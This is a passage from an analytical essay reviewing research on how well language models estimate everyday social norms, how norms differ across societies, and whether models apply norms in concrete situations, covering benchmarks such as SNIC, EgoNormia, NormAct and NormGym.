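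Strimling and colleagues suggested such a test as future research, and it isn't clear whether anyone has carried it out. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, cite a newer American study by their group, whose title includes the claim that models "outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms". They summarise it as finding that models estimate norms more accurately than most participants, but it's unclear from their summary whether the participants were estimating the average or giving their own views.

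Chatbots have beaten people on a related test in which both did the same task. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a situational judgement test, which describes a difficult social situation and asks for the most effective response. *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Claude, Microsoft Copilot and you.com's assistant chose better responses than the human participants. This is good evidence that the models' advantage doesn't depend entirely on an unequal comparison, although choosing an effective response is different from knowing how acceptable a behaviour is.

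### Predicting disagreement

An average can also hide how much people disagree. A behavior that most people find slightly rude can get the same average as one that half of people find outrageous and half don't mind, and someone deciding whether to do it would want to know the difference.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, studied how to get models to predict the full spread of people's opinions. Researchers often ask a model the same question many times and treat the replies as if they came from different people, but these replies tend to be much more alike than real people's. Dillion and colleagues instead asked models directly for the standard deviation of people's ratings, or for the share of people who would choose each answer. Both methods captured the spread better than repeated questioning did.

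The study used 144 moral scenarios, which 727 Americans rated, and opinion surveys from 32 countries. Half of the scenarios were existing ones rewritten to change how much harm or help someone caused, how vulnerable the other person was, or whether the act was intentional. Like the invented gems and gadgets in the study of blind people, these new versions are useful because they are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

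The models predicted fairly well how much people would disagree, but poorly predicted how wrong their own estimates would be. Users therefore can't rely on a model's stated confidence to tell which of its judgements about manners to distrust.

### Mumbling at the cinema

Strimling and colleagues list the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5's rating was furthest from people's average, along with the other models' errors on the same ten. A plus sign means the model rated the behaviour as more appropriate than people did.

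| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | −4.7 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Read in church | 6.4 | −3.7 | +1.6 | −4.1 | −1.5 |
| Run at a football game | 4.6 | +3.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| Read on a downtown pavement | 4.5 | +3.2 | +2.2 | −1.2 | +3.1 |
| Run in one's own room | 5.2 | +2.9 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +1.1 |
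| Kiss at the cinema | 4.6 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| Mumble at the cinema | 4.0 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| Read in class | 7.9 | −2.6 | −0.2 | −5.7 | −4.9 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.4 | +2.5 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.9 | +2.4 | +2.5 | −3.7 | +3.1 |

All four models rated mumbling at the cinema at least two points too low and kissing there too high. But GPT-4.5 made its worst error on waving to a friend in one's own room, where the other models erred only slightly and in the opposite direction. For three more scenarios, at least one model erred in the opposite direction to GPT-4.5.

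The researchers offer explanations for three of the errors. People may have taken "read in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture with everyone else, while some models treated it as reading a book during the service. Films and novels may make kissing at the cinema seem more welcome than it is to people sitting nearby. "Mumble" usually sounds negative, but mumbling may be the most considerate way to speak at the cinema. Because the models tend to make the same mistakes, the researchers tentatively suggest that these mistakes may show the limits of what a system can learn from patterns in text.

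I don't think the errors show a general limit on learning from text, because such a limit can't explain a mistake that one model makes and a similar model avoids. GPT-5 also learned from text, and it was slightly too favourable about reading in church, so learning from text evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning that people read there.

The errors that all four models share are better candidates, but there are fewer of them than the table suggests. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so one model's errors account for 8% to 36% of the variation in another's. A little of the correlation comes from the human data. The researchers compared every model with the same human averages, so when an average was too high by chance, all the models looked too low. By a rough calculation, this alone would produce a correlation of about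 0.1.

The shared errors also follow a pattern that the researchers don't mention, which is that the models' estimates were more extreme than people's average ratings. On five of the ten scenarios (the two about running, and those about kissing, mumbling and drinking water), all four models missed by more than a point in the same direction. People's averages for these five were all between 4.0 and 5.4, near the middle of the scale, and the models' estimates were always further towards the nearer end.

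An average near the middle may mean that people disagreed, or that they pictured different things. Some participants may have imagined a player running at the football game and others a spectator running through the stands. If so, the models rated only one reading when they should have averaged over several. They would then have failed to predict disagreement, and Dillion and colleagues' results suggest that a better question might partly fix this. This explanation is at least as plausible as a lack of lived experience, but five scenarios from a list of one model's worst errors are too few to establish it.

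One could test the researchers' suggestion by asking people who know a situation only from language, such as the many people outside the United States who have read about American football games but never gone to one. If they also think running there is perfectly appropriate, while Americans who go to games don't, the error probably comes from lacking the experience. If they agree with the Americans, the models' mistake needs another explanation. One could also check whether newer models still make the shared errors, since the four tested here are now out of date.

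### Before the feedback

The models in Strimling and colleagues' study had all received human feedback, and some had trained on images, so their success can't show what a model can learn from text alone. Examining a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, helps show where a model's judgements come from.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested the base versions of four models: Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They used 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, which Delphi had learned from, and turned each into a claim for the models to mark true or false, such as that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. When asked directly, the smaller Llama did little better than guessing and the larger one was right about 75% of the time. The chatbot versions did better, by about eight percentage points for the two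 Llamas.

So far this looks like support for Jiang and colleagues, who thought that models need moral lessons. But Alizadeh and colleagues then used a method that draws judgements out of a base model without telling it any of the right answers. The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model itself. Roughly, it tries to make this score as high as possible:

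Σ log *p*(label of a claim | the claim and all the other labels) − a penalty for contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the others. For example, a model shown "it's rude to read a friend's diary" marked true should easily predict that "it's fine to open a neighbour's post" is false. The penalty stops the method from accepting contradictory labels. The search begins with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes a label for a claim, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score so that it doesn't get stuck.

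The labels found this way agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time for all four models. This was better than the chatbot versions, even when they were given many human-labelled examples, and about as good as training on the human labels.

On a second benchmark, ETHICS, the smaller Llama's accuracy on everyday moral judgements rose from 65% to 86%, and Mistral's from 67% to 96%. The method helped much less with questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, raising the smaller Llama's accuracy from 52% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues think such questions are hard because they involve weighing consequences. In their example, the model must judge whether it is more pleasant to play hide and seek with a little brother who giggles or with one who gets tired enough to nap without whining. People could reasonably disagree about that, so the low scores may be partly due to the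 questions themselves.

These results suggest that the base models already contained much of the moral judgement, and that later training makes it easier to elicit. GPT-3's poor score is therefore weaker evidence that it lacked moral knowledge, because a base model can answer direct questions badly and still contain most of what it needs to answer them well.

But these results don't quite show that ordinary text is enough. The Norm Bank and ETHICS had been public for years before developers trained these models, so the training text may have included some of the questions and answers, and Alizadeh and colleagues don't report checking for this. Recent web text also contains many chatbot answers, which human feedback has shaped. ETHICS also excludes questions on which people disagreed, which leaves mostly clear cases. A model that judges those correctly may still be unable to tell whether people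 would rate eating on a bus a 4 or a 6.

### Advice that people like

The psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues tested whether people find a model's moral reasoning convincing. Their 2025 paper compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 participants rated the model's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In another study in the same paper, people rated the model's explanations of moral judgements slightly above those of ordinary participants. In an early version of the paper, quoted in Scientific American, the researchers wrote that language models have "in some respects" reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

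In the study, people recruited online liked the model's advice, but they were not experts, and a hard dilemma has no known correct answer to check the advice against. If expertise in ethics means seeing considerations that most people miss, most people may be poor judges of who has it. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

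GPT-4o was trained on human feedback, so a contest decided by human ratings also tests almost exactly what it was trained for. Appiah seems to write to give good advice and interest his readers, and he may sometimes tell a correspondent something unwelcome.

Style may also matter. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's without knowing which were which. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the model's writing style and points out that undergraduates wrote the human answers. Appiah writes much better than most undergraduates, so style is a less obvious explanation for the newer result, but readers could still prefer an even, sympathetic tone to a columnist's wit.

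### What happens after somebody is rude

Knowing a norm includes knowing whether people will object when someone breaks it. For example, a person may know that shouting into a phone in a lift is rude without knowing whether anyone will say something. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) call these expectations about enforcement "metanorms" and ask whether models predict them as well as they predict what is acceptable.

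*Beyond Right and Wrong* reports that language models were better at rating how wrong a situation was than at predicting how onlookers would react. GPT-5.2, Gemini and most of the other commercial models rated wrongness about as people did, although Claude and the freely downloadable models overestimated it. For onlookers' reactions, the downloadable models predicted anger too often, by up to 27%, and the commercial ones predicted too much contempt from strangers and distant acquaintances, by up to 18%. Overall, the models overpredicted how much people would punish and intervene.

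Reporting bias may be part of the reason. People tell stories about the passenger who told a man on the phone to be quiet, but seldom about the many journeys on which nobody complained. A reader of those stories could correctly learn that loud phone calls annoy people but still greatly overestimate how often anyone confronts the caller. Someone who makes such journeys every day knows that people usually say nothing.

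## Do language models know how norms differ between societies?

In those tests, the models mostly had to predict ratings by Americans, and models train on a great deal of text by and about Americans. To advise someone moving to Algeria or Japan, a model would also need to know how expectations there differ from those elsewhere.

### Opinions on divorce

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, compared several early models with the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries said how justifiable they found 19 things, such as divorce and stealing. For GPT-3, the researchers started a sentence such as "In Brazil getting a divorce is" and compared the probabilities the model gave to two opposite endings:

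log ( *p*("right") / *p*("wrong") )

The score is positive if "right" is the more probable ending. Averaged over five such pairs of endings, the scores correlated with the survey's results at 0.41. The correlation was 0.85 for less disputed matters, such as killing people, that English speakers had rated. The models also did better on rich Western countries than on others.

Extra training on the survey's answers raised the correlation for GPT-2, an even older model, from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic that it hadn't trained on. But the extra training made its estimates of English speakers' norms worse. Ramezani and Xu couldn't tell whether the original training text contained too little about other countries' norms or described them from an English-speaking outsider's point of view. If the text had the second problem, a learner could read any number of books about a country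 and still learn mostly what had surprised the visitors who wrote them.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models, most of them newer, on the same survey. The best, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90. The average correlation across all models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions.

Both studies calculated the correlation over every combination of country and topic, so a correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence that a model has learned how norms differ between countries. People in most countries condemn stealing more than divorce, so a model could score well by reproducing differences between topics, even if it gave the same ratings for every country. A better test is to take one behaviour at a time and check whether the model can identify where people accept it more.

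### Size and pattern

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for such a test. Its survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, combined 15 behaviours (such as singing, arguing and eating) with 10 situations (such as on a bus, at a funeral and in a job interview) to make 150 scenarios. The 25,422 participants, from 90 societies, each rated some of these scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) describes the similarities between societies as "much greater than the differences".

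Eriksson and colleagues (2026) used this survey to test GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give each scenario. They then measured separately how well the model captured the size and the pattern of the differences between societies.

Suppose people in four societies rate eating on a bus, and three models estimate each society's average rating. The numbers in this example are invented.

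| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Society B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Society C | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Society D | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Size of differences, compared with the survey | | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Correlation with the survey | | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The size is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across the societies, divided by the standard deviation of the survey's averages. The pattern is the correlation between the estimates and the survey's averages. Model 1 puts the societies in the right order but too close together. Model 2 has differences of the right size between the wrong societies. Model 3 gets both the size and the pattern wrong. All three models are exactly right about the average of all four societies (1.0).

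The real models were most like model 3. The table gives their averages over the 150 scenarios and two measures of how well they did within each society.

| Model | Size of differences | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Respondents with a larger error than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
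| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

A model can achieve high correlations within societies while having learned little that is particular to each one. People in all 90 societies presumably consider talking at a party more appropriate than shouting at a funeral, and having learned such shared norms would account for much of the correlation in any of them.

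The last column compares the models' estimates with respondents' own ratings, which is unfair to the respondents in the same way as this research group's American study. Even so, the models beat a far smaller share of respondents than in that study. The share also varied between societies, from 2% to 92% for GPT-5.4.

Noise in the survey explains little of the models' failure to match the pattern. The researchers calculated that a perfect model would have scored about 0.90 despite this noise. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

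The models may underestimate the differences between societies because they know little about which societies are stricter. Someone who can't tell which are stricter will usually make smaller errors by keeping her estimates close to the overall average. If a model's estimates correlate with the survey at 0.3, its squared errors will be smallest when the estimates are about 30% as spread out as the survey's averages. The actual models' estimates were 43% to 49% as spread out, which is too much by this standard. For a user who wants the best guess about one country, the bigger problem is therefore that the models know too little about which societies are stricter. But anyone who used these estimates to study how much norms vary would conclude that societies are more alike than they are.

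### Was the test at fault?

The survey might have ranked the societies wrongly, since its samples weren't representative and 70% of respondents in the average society were students. Eriksson and colleagues found that students' average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the full samples, but this is limited reassurance because students made up most of those samples. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its correlation with the students' ratings was still only 0.30, which is stronger evidence that the high share of students doesn't explain the model's poor match with the survey. The survey's results on broad values, such as belief in God, also agreed fairly well with representative surveys, but that check didn't cover everyday norms.

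Within each society, the models' estimates for the 150 scenarios were more spread out than people's ratings, by a third or more, so a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers probably doesn't explain why the models underestimated the differences between societies. Asking the question more directly or using a scale from 0 to 100 changed little. The estimated differences were still only 41% to 55% of the measured size.

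A more promising explanation is that English prompts don't bring out what a model has learned from text in other languages. The researchers repeated their questions for 16 societies and 30 scenarios in a language used in the original survey. The correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The differences between societies in the models' answers also grew, which closed 22% to 69% of the gap between their size and that of the real differences.

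Larger differences are not necessarily more accurate, though. If a model tends to give higher numbers in Turkish than in German, Turkey and Germany will look more different whatever their norms are. To check for this, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. The added differences matched the survey better for two models but not for the other two.

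Algeria and Saudi Arabia are an even cleaner comparison, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the differences between them. For each point by which the two countries' ratings differed in the survey, the models' estimates differed by an average of −0.02 to 0.10 points with English prompts and −0.19 to 0.06 points with Arabic prompts. A perfect model's estimates would have differed by 1 point. We would expect the models' results from a learner that knew little more about the two countries than that both are conservative and Arab. It would be making the same kind of mistake as the blind people who inferred that hippos have fur because they are mammals, but the results don't show that this is why the models failed.

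The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But these default ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely their survey ratings matched each model's default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

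Eriksson and colleagues give three possible explanations that they can't separate. The models may have learned too little about particular societies, they may have learned more than the prompts bring out, or they may be bad at turning what they have learned into numbers. There is weak evidence that the prompts matter. GPT-5 and Gemini, which produced some hidden reasoning before each answer, had higher correlations across societies than GPT-5.4 and Claude, which answered straight away, though even Gemini, the best of the four, reached only 0.33. The evidence is weak because four models are very few and these differ in many other ways.

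### Kissing and newspapers

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others, and the behaviours that were difficult for one model were mostly difficult for the others. The table shows GPT-5's results for eight of the 15 behaviours. The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of the behaviour would see as the main problem. The last column gives the share who answered that it was vulgar, out of those who called it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense.

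| Behaviour | GPT-5's correlation across societies | Share who chose "vulgar" |
|---|---|---|
| Kiss on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirt | 0.58 | 46% |
| Swear | 0.42 | 46% |
| Listen to music on headphones | 0.31 | 10% |
| Shout in anger | 0.23 | 20% |
| Use a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Read the newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talk | 0.07 | 13% |

Across the 15 behaviours, the four models' average performance correlated at 0.88 with the share of people who chose "vulgar". This link remained after the researchers allowed for how much societies disagreed about each behaviour. Larger disagreements could have helped the models because they make societies easier to put in order. The researchers found no similar advantage for behaviours that people called inconsiderate or senseless.

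Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about how societies differ over vulgar behaviour, which would be a form of reporting bias. Guidebooks warn tourists about kissing in public, for example, but hardly any mention whether reading a newspaper in a restaurant is ruder in one country than in another. Their suggestion also partly fits the earlier prediction that people who learn from language will know most about the norms whose breaches others complain about. But people surely complain about angry shouting too, and GPT-5 was poor at telling where it is more acceptable. A reader may learn from complaints that shouting is rude, but to learn where it is ruder, she needs writing that compares societies or describes the same behaviour in many of them.

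A test of how norms changed over time also fits this account. For 26 societies, the researchers had ratings from about twenty years earlier, and they asked the models to estimate those too. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude got the direction of change right for only 46% to 52% of scenarios, while always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. Gemini was right for 65%. GPT-5's and Claude's estimates of how much each norm had changed correlated weakly with the real changes, but only when the scenarios included listening to music on headphones. Other researchers had already documented that people became more accepting of this as portable players spread.

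Another possible explanation is that norms about kissing are easier to work out. The 2025 paper by Eriksson and colleagues found that whether people consider something vulgar depends almost entirely on the behaviour, while whether they consider it inconsiderate or senseless depends mostly on the situation. It also found that societies which put care and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity are more permissive in general, especially of vulgar behaviour, but less permissive of inconsiderate behaviour. A model that knew roughly how traditional a society was could therefore use inference from kind, applied to societies instead of animals, to make a decent guess about kissing there in all ten situations, without any text about kissing in that society. This knowledge would help less with most ordinary behaviours, because the general permissiveness of less traditional societies and their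 dislike of inconsiderate behaviour have opposite effects.

One could test this on societies that are more or less relaxed about kissing than their general values would predict. A model that learned from text about kissing in those places should get some of these exceptions right, while one that inferred the norm from how traditional the society is should get them wrong.

Both explanations rest on few behaviours. Only kissing, flirting and swearing had high shares of "vulgar" answers, and the first two are closely related. For GPT-5, the link held when the researchers left out any one behaviour, but at least two of these three always remained. A study with many more behaviours, including vulgar ones unrelated to sex or swearing, would show whether vulgarity is what matters.

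### Moral values outside the West

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, studied broader values instead of everyday behaviour. They asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about care, equality, proportionality (the idea that rewards should match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, reports that the researchers compared the models' estimates with answers from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's age and sex mix.

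The models tended to overestimate how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia cared about these values and underestimate how much people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia did. Their errors were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Prompting the models in local languages didn't remove the errors, and a second questionnaire, covering 63 countries, gave a similar result. Atari, one of the researchers, suspects two causes, the training text and the human feedback that developers use to make chatbots polite.

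Some of the gap may come from how people fill in questionnaires. People in some countries are more likely to agree with any survey statement, and a model that didn't allow for this would seem to underestimate their moral concern. The study also mostly used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

The models underestimated how much people in most countries care about purity. This is consistent with their relative success on kissing and flirting, even though Eriksson and colleagues link vulgarity to purity, because a model can rank societies roughly correctly on purity and still score all of them too low.

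It is less clear that models know Western everyday norms better. Eriksson and colleagues found smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. But norms in those societies were also closer to the world average, and their ratings varied more between scenarios. Most of the link with development disappeared once the researchers accounted for both. For each point by which a society's survey ratings departed from the average of all societies, the models' estimates moved by 0.18 to 0.29 points for Western societies and by 0.26 to 0.44 points for Asian ones. So the models may do well on Western societies largely because those societies' norms are less unusual.

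In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) also found large gaps between models' and people's answers to a moral questionnaire across 19 cultural contexts. He asks whether models represent human values or merely average them.

### Young, single and childless

Norms also differ between groups within a country. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb from the Social Chemistry collection. They compared the models' answers with those of 100 Americans who had answered the same question when the collection was made, and found which groups of these people each model's answers were closest to.

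Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two were closest to people aged 30 to 39. Every model was closest to people who had never married and to people without children. Eight were closest to people earning between $75,000 and $100,000 a year, but the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning less than $30,000. The researchers conclude that models reflect the views of younger and wealthier adults, though the evidence is more consistent for youth than for wealth.

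Even the result on age is uncertain. People in their twenties are less likely to be married or have children, so the three findings may largely come from the same few respondents. With 100 people in total, some of the groups must have been small, and the list of closest groups doesn't show how much closer they were than the others. By the study's own measure, the 100 people agreed with each other no more than they would have by chance. When answers vary that much, one or two different people can easily change a small group's most common answer.

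## Can language models apply norms in a particular situation?

Language models are good at rating how appropriate a behaviour is when the scenario is described in one line, such as laughing at a job interview. But whoever wrote that line has already picked out the relevant behaviour and setting and left out the irrelevant details. People in real situations don't get such a summary.

Suppose a guest at a dinner party sees the host bring out a large dish of prawns that smell wrong. First, she has to notice which norms apply. The norms of thanking the host and not criticising the cooking apply at nearly every dinner, but the norm of warning people of danger applies at this one only because of the smell. Then she has to weigh them. She should keep quiet about dry chicken, but not about food when somebody might fall ill, and she can still spare the host some embarrassment by telling him privately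 in the kitchen. Finally, she has to actually tell him, before the others start eating. Many people who would give the right answer on a questionnaire would leave their own prawns uneaten and say nothing, which illustrates Ryle's point that being able to recite a rule is different from being able to apply it.

The question "Is it rude to tell a host that the prawns are off?" tests only how well a model weighs competing considerations, and it tests that only in part, because it leaves out who else is there and how well the people know each other.

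### Which mug?

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) introduces SNIC, which tests whether models notice a relevant norm by using requests that are ambiguous without it. In one scene, Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor for "the mug". There is one clean mug within reach and two dirty ones. Jordan presumably wants the clean one, because people cook with clean things, but would want a dirty one if they were washing up. SNIC covers seven norms about cooking, serving, cleaning and hazards, and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to deal with a hazard before dirty dishes.

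Given only the description, GPT-4.1 chose the expected object 57% of the time, and the average for 12 models was 44%. When Abrams and colleagues added a more formal description and a list of all the norms, GPT-4.1's score rose to 99.6% and the average to 71%. They conclude that models don't know such norms well, and suggest that people rarely write these norms down, just as hardly anyone writes that you shouldn't use a stranger's toothbrush.

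The models' low scores look less bad beside the human results. The researchers showed 120 handwritten scenes to 210 people and kept the 51 in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. They then generated 9,000 scenes from these by swapping objects and settings. Even on the 51 scenes they kept, only half of people's answers named the expected object alone, and another third named it along with other objects. The models they tried on the same 51 scenes scored between 39% and 69%. The comparison is rough because people could tick several objects, but it gives little reason to think the models did worse than people.

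The list of norms also indicated what sort of answer the researchers wanted. It didn't match norms to scenes, so GPT-4.1 could evidently do that itself. Most of its failures therefore seem to come from missing information in the prompt. Unlike the models, Taylor could glance at what Jordan was cooking or ask "Which one?" These models are now old, and it isn't clear whether anyone has tested newer ones on SNIC.

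### Through somebody else's eyes

Video shows more of what a person on the spot would see. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about what the camera wearer should do next in 1,077 clips from a collection of first-person footage. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the wearer has to help without getting stuck too. Models chose among five actions and then among five justifications.

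The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video, it scored 22.1%, slightly less than it would have by always choosing the same option. The researchers read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

That division is less certain than it seems. The researchers created tempting wrong options by altering details of the real scene and choosing actions that would suit the altered version. A model that overlooked one of those details would tend to pick the matching wrong action, and its explanation could then look like bad judgement. The models also had no sound and saw only one frame per second, with the frames pasted into a single picture. At the dinner, they could easily miss the wince of the first guest to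 try a prawn.

A pilot study for *EgoGapBench* (2026) found another kind of mistake, using 543 of these questions. When an option describing something that happens in the video was added, GPT-4o and Gemini often chose it, and their accuracy fell. Adding an unrelated action did not have this effect. The models apparently confused what someone in the scene was doing with what the wearer should do.

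GPT-4o got only 39.8% on EgoNormia, but it can reason about norms when the question is simpler. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested it on five norms and found it 98.75% accurate from text and 92.5% from images.

### The unwashed cup

More recent models still often miss unstated norms. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro a first-person picture of a simulated scene and had them write a plan for an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, from a list of possible actions. Every goal could be reached politely or rudely, and the instructions didn't mention the norm. Across 550 scenarios, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In the scenarios that called for washing a used dish or returning a shared object, no plan included doing so.

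The researchers then gave the models various hints. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Hint | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects, with no norm | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |

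A description that mentioned no norm helped Gemini almost as much as stating the rule. So Gemini could usually supply the norm once somebody had pointed out the relevant facts, even though the picture already showed them. Like Connolly's blind participants, it didn't use its knowledge without being prompted. Lack of experience is unlikely to explain this, since the description gave Gemini no new experience.

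But the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm each scenario was testing. A writer who mentions a dirty cup on the table has already identified most of what is relevant to the norm. The result therefore shows where the difficulty lies, but not that it is small.

The instructions may also partly explain the failure. A person told to do one simple task in a simulated kitchen might leave the cup unwashed too, assuming that washing it wasn't part of the task. It would help to know how people do with the same brief instructions. Training is another likely cause, because developers reward models for completing the task a user has set, and seldom for noticing something the user left out.

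### Norms that nobody has written down

Some norms exist only in one office or family, so a newcomer can't have read about them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and post offices, each with an arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape the queue should take. A red X appeared for one step on anyone who broke the norm. The model had 200 steps to run errands and work out the norm, then had to run new errands without breaking it.

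Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the new episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7%, so it had much more trouble working out the norm than following it. People scored 88%, but this figure uses the best performance on each norm, so a typical person would presumably do worse.

The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after they received a red X themselves, less after somebody else received one, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody was allowed to come within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents came that close 173 times without receiving a red X, but the model kept its belief until it was penalised for one of its own moves. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally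 on that and on their own mistakes. In the experiments described earlier, three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing an adult do something once.

A lack of experience is a poor explanation here too, because the test supplied the experience and the models made little use of it. The prompt may explain some of the failure, because it contained the last ten steps and a running list of violations, but no running list of moves that nobody had objected to. Still, 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so the ten steps in GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt probably included around thirty counterexamples.

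Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. The best training raised the model's success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. Real newcomers face a further difficulty, because people rarely show disapproval as clearly as the red X used in the test.

### Who may speak up?

When models notice a norm, more of their remaining mistakes are about how to weigh it. In NormAct, models sacrificed the goal to the norm, or the norm to the goal, in 6.8% of trials without hints and 21.9% of trials with the specific rule. Rezaei and colleagues found a similar pattern on EgoNormia, where mistakes about which norm should come first made up a larger share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors than of GPT-4o's, and a larger share still of people's. So mistakes in weighing norms are partly what remains once a learner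 gets the easier things right.

A broken norm creates its own conflict, because people also have norms about who may object. *Beyond Right and Wrong*, which found that models expect too much punishment, asked 871 Americans how onlookers would and should react to 450 everyday violations, depending on whether they were close friends or relatives of the offender, acquaintances, or strangers. People expected those close to the offender to do nothing 22% of the time, acquaintances 38% and strangers 60%. They expected direct confrontation 35% of the time from those close to the offender and 8% of the time from strangers.

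Models reproduced this pattern poorly. Freely downloadable models greatly overestimated how much acquaintances would gossip. When the researchers asked what onlookers *should* do, the models switched from gossip to recommending that they tell the offender off, whereas people still preferred restraint. The models also largely left out the shame and guilt that people expect in those close to an offender. These feelings matter because they lead people to put things right. The host's husband, for example, might be so ashamed of the prawns that he quietly takes them back to the kitchen.

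The models' answers also varied less than people's. People used the whole range when rating how strong an emotion would be, while every model's answers clustered near the middle. As with ratings of everyday behaviour, asking a model directly how much people would disagree might recover some of this variety.

Lived experience could matter more here than for the mugs, since reporting bias may hide how often people say nothing. But the paper also suggests causes in later training that are at least as plausible. Human feedback may reward decisive answers, and safety training may push models to condemn wrongdoing openly. All six models had been through this later training, so the study can't separate its effects from those of the text. Testing base models, which haven't had the later training, would be a good start.

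The people in the study were also guessing how others would react, and the paper notes that people tend to overestimate how much others punish. If these participants did too, the gap between the models and what onlookers really do is even larger than the reported one.

### Advice on Danish radio

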